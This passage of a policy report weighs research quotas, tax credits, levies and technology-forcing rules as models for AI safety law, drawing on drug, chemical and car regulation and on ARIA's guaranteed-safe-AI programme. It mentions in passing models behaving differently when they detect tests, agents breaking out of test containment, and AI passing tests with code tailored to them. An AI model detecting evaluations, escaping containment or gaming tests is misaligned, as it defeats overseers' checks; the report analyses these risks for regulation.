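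Outside researchers have reached different conclusions about how well the system works. The medical news site HCPLive reported an analysis of 100 follow-up trials for drugs that the FDA had approved on early evidence. Of these, 54 were late. The professional society RAPS described another paper, which found that after five or six years companies had completed only 54% of the studies set in 2009 and 2010. FDA officials objected that the paper mixed required studies with voluntary ones and ignored justified delays. RAPS also reported a newer analysis of 370 drugs approved between 2016 and 2023, which found that only 59 carried the kind of duties it examined and that companies had met them for nearly nine in ten of those drugs. Delays can matter a great deal to patients because doctors keep prescribing the drug in the meantime.

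Even so, an inspector can learn far more from a missing drug study than from a failed exploratory project. A study that finds a drug useless or dangerous still fulfils the duty, so an honest company can nearly always submit a report. Suppose half of all companies make a serious effort, 95% of these deliver a report on time, and companies that only pretend never do. A missing report then raises the chance that the company was pretending from 50% to about 95%. A failure in the exploratory project, which had a 5% chance of success, raised it only to 51%.

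### Tests that chemical companies must carry out

Chemical tests are even easier to specify. Under section 4 of the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) can require manufacturers to test a chemical's effects on health and the environment. In one order, the EPA gave companies 390 days to measure how a chemical breaks down in water at different levels of acidity. Its orders usually identify the test by its number in a set of internationally agreed methods. A laboratory with no stake in the chemical can run the test, and another can repeat it.

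For decades, though, the EPA ordered few tests. The GAO, Congress's auditor, reported in *Toxic Substances* that by 1991 the EPA had received results for only 22 chemicals and had assessed 13 of them. In 2006 the GAO reported that the EPA had required testing for fewer than 200 of the 62,000 chemicals that were on the market when it began its reviews in 1979. A voluntary programme had meanwhile produced data on about 2,800 chemicals, but companies had declined to provide data on more than 200 others that they made or imported in large quantities.

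Much of the difficulty came before testing began. GAO's *Chemical Regulation* reported that the EPA had to issue a formal regulation for each set of chemicals, which could take three to five years, while companies needed only another two to two and a half years to do the testing. Congress amended the law in 2016 to let the EPA issue orders to companies instead of regulations. The EPA has since issued such orders for 15 chemicals, according to its *List of Chemicals Subject to Section 4 Test Orders*.

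Companies can also challenge an order in court. In March 2022 the EPA ordered seven companies to test the long-term toxicity of a solvent called 1,1,2-trichloroethane, according to the appeals court's opinion (Henderson, 2024). The EPA argued that it needed the disputed study, on how the solvent affects reproduction in birds, to fill a gap in its data. The court overturned the order because the EPA had "failed to provide substantial evidence" that the test was necessary, according to E&E News' *DC Circuit tosses EPA chemical test orders*.

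An AI law could order studies in the same way if the regulator can specify the question and the method. For example, a regulator might ask a developer to measure how often its model behaves differently when it recognises a test, using an agreed set of tasks and a fixed number of runs. But before ordering an exploratory project, the regulator might have to convince a court that the project was necessary. That would be hard for a project with a 5% chance of success if a court can reject even an order for a standard test on birds for lack of evidence.

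### A third of the research budget

In 2024 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and many co-authors proposed a much larger quota in the journal Science, calling on major technology companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their AI research budgets to safety and ethical use. They proposed a goal rather than a draft law, but a legislature could make it a legal requirement.

A third of the estimated $5 billion that OpenAI spent on research and development in 2024 would have been about $1.7 billion. That is roughly half of its revenue for the year, whereas Brazil requires its oil companies to spend 1% of the revenue from their best fields on research. The $1.7 billion is also roughly seven times the top of the range estimated earlier for OpenAI's safety spending.

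Brazil's electricity companies fell behind on a quota of less than 1%, so an AI developer probably could not find good uses for so much money straight away. It could spend much of the money on computing power, but it would still need researchers to decide what to run. A legislature could raise the share over several years or let companies pay outside researchers. Otherwise the fastest way to comply would be to relabel work on product reliability as safety research.

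Supporters could reply that the quota would do some good even if companies abused it. If only a fifth of OpenAI's $1.7 billion went to real safety research, that would be about $330 million, more than the highest estimate of what it was spending. This argument is reasonable if the law defines safety strictly enough to guarantee that fifth. With a loose definition, the company could fill the whole quota with its existing safety work and relabelled product work, without doing any more safety research.

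### A tax credit for safety research

Governments can also pay companies to do more research instead of ordering them to. The *AI Security Tax Incentive*, a proposal by the US advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, would give developers a 25% tax credit for research on AI security and responsible development. To qualify, a company would have to spend more than it did the year before, publish its findings and maintain a public plan for managing the risks of its models. The credit would expire after ten years so that Congress could review it.

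The value of the credit depends on details that the short proposal leaves open. Haykel's *AI Security Tax Incentives* illustrates the idea with an invented company and applies the 25% rate to everything the company spends on qualifying research. A legislature could instead apply the rate only to the increase in spending. If a company raised its qualifying spending from $100 million to $140 million, the credit would be $35 million under the first method and $10 million under the second. A tax credit normally reduces the tax bill by its full amount, but Haykel's example treats the sum as income on which the company pays no tax. At the US corporate tax rate of 21%, a $35 million credit treated this way would save the company about $7.4 million.

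| The 25% applies to | Amount | Saving if it comes off the tax bill | Saving if it is tax-free income |
|---|---|---|---|
| All $140 million | $35 million | $35 million | $7.35 million |
| Only the extra $40 million | $10 million | $10 million | $2.1 million |

The most generous version would cover seven-eighths of the cost of the extra research, and the least generous about a twentieth.

Applying the credit to all spending also makes it jump as soon as spending rises. A company that spent $100 million last year would get nothing for spending the same amount again, but could save up to $25.25 million by spending $101 million. It could collect a similar amount every year by adding a little each time. A company that spent $150 million on a large project every other year and $50 million in the years between would receive $37.5 million each time it returned to $150 million, while one that spent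 $100 million every year would receive nothing. Applying the credit only to the increase would remove the jump, but companies could still gain by moving spending between years.

The credit could pay for research that companies were going to do anyway. Haykel replies that this is why spending must exceed the previous year's. But in the example, $100 million of the $140 million isn't new, and AI companies' budgets have been growing quickly without any credit. If the company would have spent $130 million regardless, the credit would produce only $10 million of extra research. The government would then pay $3.50 for each extra dollar of research under the most generous version of the credit, and $1 if the full credit applied only to the increase. A better baseline would be the company's expected spending without the credit, but nobody can observe that.

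The proposal's definition of qualifying research would make relabelling easy. It covers eight areas, including data privacy and how people work with AI, where much ordinary product development could qualify. The US tax authority would administer the credit and could consult the government's standards institute on definitions. Haykel also expects publication to let outsiders judge whether the research is worthwhile. That would improve on Brazil's electricity scheme, whose results the public could not see when the TCU examined it. Publication would also help other developers, so a company might claim the credit for findings of little commercial value and keep the useful ones to itself.

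Another objection is that a credit rewards spending regardless of the results. This is partly an advantage for exploratory research, since a company would keep the credit if an honest attempt failed. But a credit at the same rate for all safety research would leave companies preferring incremental projects, as in the two-project example. To change that company's choice, the government would have to pay more than 58% of the exploratory project's cost and nothing towards the incremental one. Someone would then have to decide which projects were exploratory.

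Developers that make a loss have no tax bill to reduce. Haykel suggests the government could pay them the credit in cash or let them sell it to another company.

### Rewarding buyers and taking money back

Eyal-Cohen and Arbel propose combining a tax credit for safety research with incentives for consumers to buy secure AI products. They would also take tax benefits back from unsafe developers and spend the money on public safety initiatives. They argue that ordinary regulation is largely unavailable in the United States because politicians see it as handicapping American companies in a race with China. A tax incentive could make safety research profitable without making capability research unprofitable.

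The consumer incentive would let companies keep more of the benefit of exploratory research. If customers were willing to pay more for safety, and this raised the company's share in the two-project example from 10% to about 22%, the exploratory project would be as attractive as the incremental one. But the government would have to decide which products were secure enough to deserve the incentive.

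Taking money back would make the scheme depend partly on results. A company that labelled its product work as safety research and then released a dangerous system could lose at most its tax benefit, perhaps $35 million in the example, which is little compared with the damage from a serious accident. An earlier draft, which TaxProf Blog summarised, went further and proposed escalating tax penalties, with the revenue going to public research on safety. A scheme with such penalties would be harder to present as a pure incentive.

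### Paying researchers outside the companies

A levy can fund research without letting companies choose the projects. A public body comparing the two projects would look at their value to society and pick the exploratory one. It would still have to estimate their chances of success, but without dealing with a company that profits if the estimate is wrong. Companies also couldn't meet their duty by relabelling other work as research, because the duty would be to pay money.

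Brazil's electricity law makes the same companies spend 40% of their required research money themselves and pay 60% as a levy, so the two approaches can be compared directly. The levy's problems look more serious than a two-year delay in a review. The federal audit court (TCU) calculated that less than 3% of the levy money two public bodies received between 2011 and 2019 went to electricity research. The government kept much of the rest to improve its budget balance and pay down debt, and one of the two bodies, the national science fund, spent a large part on its other programmes. The court had already ruled in similar cases that governments may do this. Collection was also weak. From 2016 to 2019, the energy ministry received 256 million reais less than the companies had declared, and no agency checked the declarations against the companies' revenue.

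According to Guedes, one of the main achievements of the company-run projects was that the government could not freeze their money. This evidence comes from only one country during years of severe budget trouble, and a government could protect an AI levy by keeping it in an independent fund outside the ordinary budget. Outside researchers would also need access to frontier models, which developers control, so a levy would probably have to come with a requirement that developers grant access.

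Brazil's oil contracts require companies to pay universities and other accredited institutions directly, so the money doesn't pass through the treasury. An AI law could require developers to spend half of a safety research quota this way. Developers would still choose the projects and might favour researchers who suited them, but the work would at least take place outside their product teams. Brazil's electricity regulator, Aneel, also influenced the choice of subject by issuing calls for projects on problems that affected the whole industry. The federal audit court, the TCU, praised these calls for directing more of the companies' money to such problems.

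## Can a law demand a safety technology before it exists?

Brazil's research laws required companies to make an effort, so regulators had to judge whether the effort was genuine. A technology-forcing law avoids that judgement by requiring a result that no available technology can yet achieve. Companies have to find a way to achieve it, and inspectors only have to measure the result. *Forcing technological change*, by Lee, Veloso and colleagues, describes such a rule as a performance standard beyond what the regulated companies can normally build. The Clean Air Act of 1970 is probably the most famous American example, according to Equitable Growth (2016).

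### Car emissions

In 1970 Congress ordered carmakers to cut carbon monoxide and hydrocarbon emissions from new cars by 90% by the 1975 model year, and nitrogen oxides by the same proportion a year later. The National Academies' *State and Federal Standards for Mobile-Source Emissions* (2006) recounts that carmakers could use any technology, but that it was not clear at the time how they would meet the standards. They needed a certificate of compliance for each model. Selling a car without one carried a penalty of up to $10,000, more than the price of most new cars.

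The basic idea of the catalytic converter was older than the law. Exhaust flows over a metal such as platinum, which helps carbon monoxide and unburnt fuel react with oxygen to form carbon dioxide and water. The engineer Eugène Houdry had invented a rudimentary converter by the late 1950s, according to Live Science's *California declared war on smog in the 1970s*. But engineers still had to make one that would last 50,000 miles in an ordinary car, and the lead in petrol ruined the catalyst. Carmakers were also in no hurry. The government accused them of conspiring for years to keep emission controls off the market, and they settled the case in 1969.

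California had already found a way round the carmakers' reluctance. State law made exhaust controls compulsory once officials had certified two working devices. Carmakers said they could not be ready before the 1967 models. In 1964 the state certified four devices from independent suppliers, and the carmakers soon found they could fit their own controls to the 1966 models.

Automakers also resisted the federal deadline. In 1972 Earnest Starkman, a vice president of General Motors, told Congress that fitting catalytic converters to all 1975 models could conceivably stop the company's entire production, according to the Cry Wolf Project's *Clean Air Act of 1970*. The industry also lobbied for a one-year delay (Union of Concerned Scientists, 2017), and the government eventually granted several.

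| Pollutant | Limit, in grams per mile | Original model year | Model year when the limit took effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrocarbons | 0.41 | 1975 | 1980 |
| Carbon monoxide | 3.4 | 1975 | 1981, with some exemptions |
| Nitrogen oxides | 0.4 | 1976 | 1994 to 1996, in stages |

Carmakers missed every original date, but most new cars had a converter by 1975 because the interim limits were still strict. From 1981 carmakers widely used a three-way converter, which also removes nitrogen oxides. Much cleaner cars therefore arrived several years late, but probably much earlier than they would have without the law.

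Patent records support that conclusion. Inventors filed many more patents for emission controls each time the government tightened the limits, according to Legal Planet's *Weakening Vehicle Standards Ignores Decades of Successful Innovation* (2018). *Linking induced technological change, and environmental regulation* (Lee, Veloso and Hounshell, 2011) examined patents alongside the standards that the US enacted between 1970 and 1998, and found that both carmakers and their suppliers responded with more advanced technology. However, many patents never lead to a working product, so a patent count only shows how active inventors were.

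*Regulation as the Mother of Innovation* (Taylor, Rubin and Hounshell, 2005) studied equipment that removes sulphur dioxide from power plant smoke. It found that regulation stimulated invention more than public research money did, and that companies began inventing when they merely expected regulation. This is a good argument for choosing a technology-forcing rule over a research levy, at least where engineers already know roughly what kind of device they need.

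### Technology to stop impaired drivers

Congress tried again in 2021 with section 24220 of the Infrastructure Investment and Jobs Act. The section gave the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which writes US car safety standards, until 15 November 2024 to require new cars to have technology that stops impaired people from driving. In 2023, 12,429 people died in crashes in which at least one driver was over the usual legal alcohol limit, about 30% of all US road deaths.

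A system can comply by monitoring how a person drives, measuring the driver's blood alcohol, or both. It must work accurately and "passively". NHTSA takes "passively" to mean without any action by the people in the car, so a breathalyser that the driver has to blow into would not qualify.

Research on such a system began long before the law. In 2008 NHTSA and a carmakers' safety group started the Driver Alcohol Detection System for Safety, a programme to develop breath and touch sensors that other companies could license. Several states have fitted official vehicles with its breath sensors, but drivers have to direct their breath at the sensor. NHTSA's *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2026), a report to Congress, states that no car in production can passively measure whether a driver is over the limit.

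Mothers Against Drunk Driving (MADD) disputes this, claiming in its *HALT Fact Sheet* (2026) that the technology already exists. Many new cars have cameras that monitor the driver, but NHTSA found that most look for drowsiness, inattention or sudden illness. It knew of one announced effort to put camera-based alcohol detection into production. MADD may be right that the components exist, but two reviews NHTSA published in 2024 found no commercial product that was both accurate and passive.

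NHTSA estimates that a system for detecting impaired drivers could make millions to tens of millions of mistakes a year even if it were 99.9% accurate. Applying that error rate to every trip gives a higher number. Americans make about 227 billion driving trips a year, and an estimated 127 million of them involve a driver impaired by alcohol. A system that judged 99.9% of both sober and impaired trips correctly would stop about 127 million impaired trips and 227 million sober ones, so nearly two in three of the drivers it stopped would be sober. To reduce that share to 1%, it could wrongly stop only about one sober trip in 177,000.

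NHTSA also lacks a test, and the law on car safety standards requires one precise enough for a manufacturer to know in advance whether a car will pass. The agency has built a prototype device that imitates the breath of a drunk person, but no production car has a suitable sensor on which to try a full test. A camera system would need different tests, and NHTSA's *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2024), a request for public comment, noted that engineers have no agreed definition of "impairment". The agency must also decide what a car should do if it detects a drunk driver at speed, since stopping in a traffic lane could cause a crash.

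The delay may have causes other than immature technology. Between 2012 and 2015, Congress ordered NHTSA to issue 22 rules, and by 2022 the agency had finished six, all late, according to Legis1's *NHTSA Facing Implementation Backlog On Mandated Safety Rules* (2026). NHTSA's staff fell from 790 in 2024 to 554 in January 2026.

*KILL-SWITCH UPDATE* (Fix, 2026) reported that NHTSA still had not proposed a rule in late October 2026. The law allows an extension of up to three years, which would end in November 2027, and requires an annual report explaining the delay. The February 2026 report gave no date for a rule.

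Political support has meanwhile weakened. In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 268 to 164 to keep funding the work, according to CBT News' *House rejects GOP bid to block anti-drunken driving technology in new vehicles*. In June the House Appropriations Committee approved a spending bill that would block the money, by 34 votes to 27, as Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill Blocking Drunk Driving ‘Kill Switch’* (2026) reported. Under that bill, the transport secretary "may study" the technology instead, according to MADD. A Republican congressman, Scott Perry, has introduced a bill to repeal the requirement altogether, citing privacy and cost, according to McGreevy (2026), in *Joe Biden mandated all new vehicles come installed with a 'kill switch.'*

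In 1970 Congress wrote emission limits and deadlines for carmakers into the law itself, and carmakers that failed to meet them could not sell their cars. Section 24220 instead requires NHTSA to issue a rule, and to report to Congress every year until it does. Until the rule is issued, a carmaker without a working sensor is not breaking the law.

### What US courts have required

The 1970 Act let carmakers ask the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) for a one-year suspension of the 1975 limits if they had tried in good faith to meet them and effective technology was not available. The EPA refused, and the companies sued in *International Harvester v. Ruckelshaus* (1973). No test car had met the limits over the full 50,000 miles, so the EPA had adjusted the companies' test data and predicted that their cars would comply. The appeals court in Washington held that, once the companies had shown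 the technology was unavailable, the EPA had to show that its prediction was reliable, and that it had failed to do so.

The court also compared the EPA's two possible mistakes. A needless suspension would mean one more model year of dirtier cars, while a mistaken refusal could shut down factories. The court worried that Ford, which seemed to be ahead technically, would suffer if the EPA relaxed the limits at the last moment to rescue Ford's rivals. The EPA then granted the suspension and set the interim limits that brought converters into most 1975 cars.

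The same court was more willing to accept a prediction in *NRDC v. EPA* (1981), which concerned soot from diesel cars. The limits depended on a filter that engineers were still developing, but manufacturers had several years to finish it. The court held that the EPA could rely on such a prediction if it answered the theoretical objections, identified the main remaining steps, and gave plausible reasons to think that engineers could complete each in time.

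Car safety standards must also be "objective", which means that a test must give the same result when repeated under the same conditions, and that the result must come from instruments instead of opinions. NHTSA had ordered carmakers to protect people in a crash without relying on them to fasten a belt, which in practice meant airbags. In *Chrysler Corp. v. Department of Transportation* (1972), the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit accepted that the agency could require technology that carmakers had not yet perfected. But it threw out the specification for the crash-test dummy, which was so loose that two dummies could both satisfy it and give different readings. One judge wrote separately and disagreed that the standard was invalid.

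NHTSA specified a better dummy in 1973, but airbags were not required in all new cars until the late 1990s. Forcing a technology too quickly can also be dangerous. Manufacturers installed antilock systems in heavy trucks to meet a braking standard, but the systems malfunctioned on the road, and in 1978 another appeals court suspended part of the standard in *PACCAR v. NHTSA*.

Congress was more cautious about power plants and factories. Their emission limits must reflect the best system for reducing emissions that the EPA finds has been "adequately demonstrated", taking cost into account. Courts have held that the system need not be in routine use, and that the EPA may project from existing evidence but may not speculate. The system must also be reasonably reliable and efficient, and not exorbitantly expensive.

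The dispute over carbon capture shows how much people can disagree about whether a technology has been adequately demonstrated. In 2015 the EPA based its limit for new coal plants on capturing part of their carbon dioxide, relying heavily on a single Canadian plant, Boundary Dam. In 2024 it based its limits on 90% capture for coal plants that would keep running beyond 2038 and for heavily used new gas plants, citing Boundary Dam, a project in Texas, engineering studies and suppliers' guarantees. Opponents replied that no power plant had captured 90% of its total emissions over a sustained period. The Supreme Court declined to suspend the 2024 rule while a legal challenge continued, but in June 2025 the EPA, under a new administration, proposed to repeal it, arguing that 90% capture had not been adequately demonstrated, although the evidence had changed relatively little since 2024.

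Whatever happens to the carbon rule, the legal tests themselves still apply.

| Subject | Current test | What the agency must show |
|---|---|---|
| Car emissions | Enough time to develop and apply the necessary technology, with regard to cost | A reasoned prediction that engineers can finish in time |
| Car safety | A practicable standard, stated in objective terms, that meets a safety need | A workable technology and a repeatable test |
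| Power plants and factories | The best system that has been "adequately demonstrated", with regard to cost | Evidence from existing equipment, with reasonable projections |

Since 2024, courts have also decided what such phrases mean without deferring to an agency's reasonable interpretation. These tests limit agencies more than they limit Congress. If Congress wrote an AI safety target and a date into a statute, as it did for car emissions, a court would not normally ask whether the target was feasible.

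### Conditions for success

The two car laws suggest five conditions under which a technology-forcing rule is likely to work.

| Condition | Car emissions | Impaired drivers |
|---|---|---|
| A measurable target | Grams of pollutant per mile | A legal alcohol limit, but no finished test for passive sensors |
| A plausible technical path | Prototype converters since the 1950s | Sensors in development since 2008, not yet accurate enough |
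| Suppliers who gain from a solution | Makers of catalysts and ceramics | Makers of sensors and cameras |
| A credible penalty | No certificate, no sales | None for carmakers until a rule exists |
| A fallback if nobody succeeds | Interim limits | An extension and annual reports |

An inspector can measure a car's emissions with a probe in its tailpipe, but there is no agreed way to measure whether an AI model will act safely in new situations. Even a good test can mislead if the product detects it. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to turn their emission controls fully on when they detected a laboratory test, and on the road some of them emitted up to 40 times the legal limit for nitrogen oxides. Researchers exposed this by attaching portable instruments to cars in ordinary use. AI models can also increasingly distinguish tests from real use. Monitoring them in use would catch some bad behaviour,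 but a law meant to prevent a catastrophe cannot rely on observing one first.

Narrower targets are easier to measure. About one in 23,500 of Anthropic's test runs ended in a break-in, so a legislature could require a 90% cut, to one in 235,000. To show with 95% confidence that it had met that limit, a developer would need about 704,000 independent runs without a break-in, roughly five times as many as Anthropic reviewed. That is a lot of testing, but it is possible. The result would be valid only if the runs resembled real use and the monitors noticed every escape.

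Containment also has a plausible technical path. Engineers can list the remaining work, such as closing indirect routes to the internet and stopping a run when an agent strays, and estimate how long each step will take, so an agency could probably satisfy the 1981 diesel test for containment. It would struggle to satisfy the test for a guarantee that a highly capable model will behave well everywhere. Researchers disagree about whether some steps in Dalrymple and colleagues' programme are possible, and it is not settled what evidence an AI method would need. The converter was much further along in 1970. Engineers already had working prototypes and knew that lead was one of the main obstacles.

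Outside suppliers were important for car emissions because, unlike the carmakers, they didn't benefit if the technology failed. Catalyst manufacturers developed much of the core technology for the three-way converter, and they would sell more of it if the limits stayed strict. Security companies could similarly help contain AI agents. But outsiders usually cannot retrain a frontier model or examine its weights, whereas a catalyst maker could buy a car and test a device on it. The law might therefore have to give them access. A rule like California's, which took effect once two devices worked, would be less useful if only the developers could demonstrate a solution, because each success would bring them closer to a new legal duty.

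A fine for missing a target must be much larger than a fine for refusing to do research. In the earlier example, a company expected to lose $50 million on an exploratory project with a 5% chance of success. If the company must pay a fine unless the project succeeds, doing the research lowers its chance of paying by only five percentage points. The fine would have to exceed $1 billion to make the project worthwhile, or $2 billion if the company thought the government had only a 50% chance of collecting it. The fine for refusing to attempt the project was about $58 million. With the larger fine, the inspector doesn't have to judge effort, but 95% of the companies that honestly tried would still have to pay it.

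Governments also find it hard to punish a whole industry at once. In late November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the deadline for stronger automatic emergency brakes from 2029 to 2031. Its administrator said the technology "has not progressed as much as expected" (Perez, 2026, *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*). A safety group called the delay unnecessary. AI developers would expect similar treatment if they all missed a target, especially if the penalty was to keep every new model off the market. Smaller penalties that increase over time might be more credible. Congress allowed heavy truck engine manufacturers that miss some limits to keep selling if they pay a charge, which stops them from undercutting rivals that comply.

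Interim limits worked as a fallback for cars because an extra year of smog was harmful but tolerable, and the court in *International Harvester* could reasonably think that shutting factories would be worse. If an AI system might cause a catastrophe, releasing it too early could be far worse than releasing it too late. A legislature that believed this could let developers keep selling existing models but limit what more capable ones may do, for example by denying them unsupervised internet access until they met the target. A stricter law could require developers to prove safety before any release.

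### Whether a deadline can create the instrument

Some would argue against waiting for a good measure before setting a deadline, because nobody invests in an instrument until companies have to pass or fail by it. The history of car regulation partly supports this view. US regulators changed the driving test for emissions in 1972 and again in 1975, after Congress had set the 90% target. NHTSA specified a better crash-test dummy within a year of losing the Chrysler case, and it has been developing its artificial drunk breath to carry out section 24220. Taylor and colleagues' finding that companies begin inventing in anticipation of regulation also supports the view.

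Building these instruments was mostly an engineering problem, however. Chemists could already measure carbon monoxide in a gas, and regulators had to agree on how to drive the car during the test. AI researchers don't yet know which observations of a model would predict its behaviour in untested situations. A deadline could bring more money and people to the problem, but it couldn't guarantee an answer in time. It might also produce a bad test, since developers who have to pass it will favour an easy one. It would be safer to have an independent laboratory design the test, even if the developers paid for it.

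The rule that applies while no test exists matters as much as the deadline. Under section 24220, carmakers have no duty until NHTSA finishes a test, so they lose nothing if that takes another ten years. An AI law could reverse this by restricting the most dangerous uses of new models from a fixed date unless a test existed and the models passed it. Developers would then have a strong commercial reason to want a test that regulators trusted.

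## How far has safe-by-design AI been demonstrated?

Several approaches to safe-by-design AI may be equivalents of the prototype catalytic converter, though they are at very different stages. Researchers are trying to prove mathematically that a system will stay within set limits, build an AI that makes predictions but has no goals, keep dangerous knowledge out of a model's training data, and train models to have a good character.

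### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues apply the term "guaranteed safe AI" to systems that come with a quantitative safety guarantee that someone else can check. Such a system needs three things besides the AI itself. A world model describes mathematically what happens when the AI acts. A safety specification sets out which outcomes are acceptable. A verifier checks whether the AI keeps to the specification in the world model. A typical guarantee would have this form:

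P(the system breaks the specification within a set time, if the world model is correct) ≤ δ

The number δ is the largest risk people are willing to accept, and ideally the public would have a say in choosing it. The AI can be a neural network that nobody understands, as long as the verifier can check what it does. This counts as safe by design because the AI's safety comes from the structure of the whole system.

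Supporters hope that AI will become safer the way bridges did. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, according to Dalrymple and colleagues, but a better theoretical understanding later reduced the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade. Engineers already write safety specifications for narrow automated systems, for instance to stop robots from colliding. It is still unclear whether this method can work for AI that deals with people, markets or the internet.

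### A worked example

Suppose an AI controller orders a drug for a hospital pharmacy. The numbers below are invented.

- **World model:** The pharmacy can store 100 boxes and uses at most 40 a day. A delivery arrives every night, except that each one has a one-in-1,000 chance of failing, independently of the others.
- **Specification:** The chance of running out during a year must be at most 0.1%.
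- **Verifier:** A program runs the controller on every possible stock level from 0 to 100 and confirms that it always orders enough to refill the store.

If one delivery fails, the pharmacy still has at least 60 boxes for the next day, which is enough, so it can run out only if deliveries fail two nights in a row. A year contains 364 pairs of consecutive nights, and the chance that both deliveries in a given pair fail is one in a million. The chance of running out during the year is therefore at most 364 in a million, or about 0.04%, so the controller meets the specification.

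Now suppose that deliveries usually fail because of storms or strikes, which tend to last. The chance of a failure after a normal night is still 1 in 1,000, but the chance of another failure the next night is 20%. The pharmacy's chance of running out could then be about 7% a year, 70 times the limit. If a new treatment guideline raised daily use to 60 boxes, a single failed delivery would be enough to exhaust the stock, and the chance of at least one in a year is about 31%. In both cases the proof is valid but doesn't apply, because the world model was wrong.

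Dalrymple and colleagues give a formula for this kind of uncertainty. If the chance that the world model is wrong is at most ε at each of n steps, a controller that provably meets its specification in the model will meet it in reality with a probability of at least (1 − ε)^n. If ε is one in 1,000 per day, this lower bound is only 69% over a year. Raising it to 99.9% would require an ε of no more than about one in 365,000 per day. For a power-grid controller that acts every second, the same yearly bound would require an ε of about one in 31.5 billion per step.

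The verifier can't determine ε, so engineers have to estimate it from experience. To show with 95% confidence that the pharmacy's model is wrong on fewer than one day in 365,000, they would need about 1.1 million days of records without an error. They could collect these in three years from a thousand similar pharmacies, if the errors were independent. Engineers could never collect enough comparable records for a system that people use in constantly changing ways.

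### What ARIA has tried

Britain has tested these ideas through its research agency ARIA, whose Safeguarded AI programme began in mid-2024 and is due to finish at the end of 2027. Dalrymple was the programme's first director. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* gives the budget as £59 million.

The programme originally aimed to show that frontier AI could do valuable work in critical industries under mathematical guarantees. Its current director, Ammann, writes in *Safeguarded AI* that this was meant to build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only through "gatekeepers", systems that verify what the AI does. ARIA has since dropped two central parts of that plan.

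In late 2025 ARIA cancelled the machine-learning part of its Safeguarded AI programme, which would have given £18 million to a non-profit to develop AI that could work with the programme's tools. ARIA had already paid for up to five teams to spend three and a half months preparing full proposals. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that the programme would probably have rejected all the proposals, because ordinary frontier models were likely to develop most of the necessary abilities anyway. ARIA moved the money to its mathematical tools.

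ARIA also cancelled the next round of funding for software that controls physical systems. ARIA explains that frontier AI had advanced faster than it projected, and that its assumption that high-risk AI might not become openly available had proved wrong. Ammann adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The cancellation removed a planned test of whether the guarantees work outside software, but the reasons given for it do not show that the guarantees are mathematically impossible.

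Projects that ARIA had already funded are continuing. One team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of the processes and identified the most promising uses. It is now working with industrial partners to build and test products, but ARIA doesn't report that any AI is running a real supply chain under a guarantee.

Since May 2026 the programme has focused on cybersecurity, with £22 million for eight projects that will test whether AI can help produce proofs for software and hardware in everyday use, including code on millions of Android devices. The call for applications, described in Innovate UK Business Connect's *Safeguarded AI*, offered "blue teams" up to £3.5 million each to build verified systems and a "red team" up to £3 million to attack them.

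Under the new focus, a successful result could be a proof that a firewall has no exploitable flaw. That would protect the firewall from attackers, including AI agents, but would not show how an AI model will behave. The eight projects also cover containing agents, which is probably the most relevant work for AI developers. Verified software could have closed the routes that OpenAI's agents used in July 2026 if its specification had also covered the internal service for installing software.

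### The cost of proofs

Ammann reports that verified software components withstood attacks by red teams in a programme run by DARPA, the US military research agency. The teams attacked real machines, including a manned helicopter, that ran verified components such as seL4, the core of an operating system.

Formally verified software has taken a lot of work to build. *seL4* (Klein et al., 2009) describes a proof of about 200,000 lines for roughly 8,700 lines of code, which took around 20 person-years. At that rate, verifying a million-line program would take about 2,300 person-years. It may take even longer, since the effort has historically scaled poorly with the size of the system, according to Ammann.

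AI could make this much cheaper because nobody has to trust the AI that writes the proof. A small program called a proof checker goes through every step and rejects the proof if any step is invalid. The same checker can be used for proofs written by people and by AI. Dalrymple argued in the ARIA interview that requiring a proof also makes cheating harder, because an AI can pass a set of tests by writing code that works only on those tests, while a proof has to cover every case.

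Some proofs are hard to find but easy to check. For example, engineers can show that a controller keeps a power grid's frequency stable by finding a quantity that always falls until the frequency is back to normal. If the controller halves any deviation every second, the square of the deviation is such a quantity, because it drops by three-quarters every second. If a neural network controls a complicated grid, writing a suitable formula by hand may be infeasible. ARIA hopes that a second neural network can learn one, which a simpler program then checks.

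People still have to decide what to prove. As proofs become easier to produce, Ammann expects trust to depend more on the specifications and assumptions, which humans must examine carefully. In the pharmacy example, a controller with unlimited storage could meet the specification by ordering a thousand boxes a day and throwing most of them away, unless someone thought to limit waste. ARIA is therefore also funding tools that help people find unusual cases and hidden assumptions.

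This limits how much money AI can save. If engineers spend four-fifths of their effort on proofs and the rest on the specification and world model, free proofs would cut the total cost to a fifth. At the seL4 rate above, a million lines of code would still take hundreds of person-years. AI may also help to write specifications, but somebody would have to check that they match what people intended.

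### Objections to formal guarantees

Critics doubt that anyone can model the world accurately enough. The weather is chaotic, people are unpredictable, and even with a perfect theory of physics, predicting whether a new molecule is toxic would require detailed facts about human cells. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge the point about toxicity and discuss the general objection at some length.

They reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty, so that the guarantee weakens where knowledge is poor. This is right, but it may leave very little of the guarantee. In the pharmacy example, an honest modeller who didn't know whether failures came in runs would have to assume that they might. The controller would then fail its specification, and the hospital would need a larger store. For an AI that advises millions of people, almost no answer might pass if the model had to allow for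 everything they might do with it.

Their approach to human behaviour has the same difficulty. The model can list everything a person might do, rather than predict what they will do, and require the system to be safe in every case. This works well for a robot that must not hit anyone who walks in front of it, because the robot can stop, but a chatbot's only equivalent is refusing to answer.

Another reply is that an AI capable of causing a catastrophe would have to carry out complicated plans reliably, so sufficiently accurate models of the world must be possible. This argument is weaker than it looks, because such an AI needs to understand only one route to disaster, while the people who write the world model have to cover all of them. The AI's own model may also be in a form that no human can audit.

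Dalrymple and colleagues also point out that every safety method depends on assumptions about the world. For example, testers assume that the situations they test resemble those the system will meet later. With a world model, others can at least examine the assumptions. This seems to be their best argument for regulation in particular. A regulator who reads the assumption that the pharmacy's deliveries fail independently can ask for the delivery records, but has much less to check when a developer only expresses general confidence in its tests.

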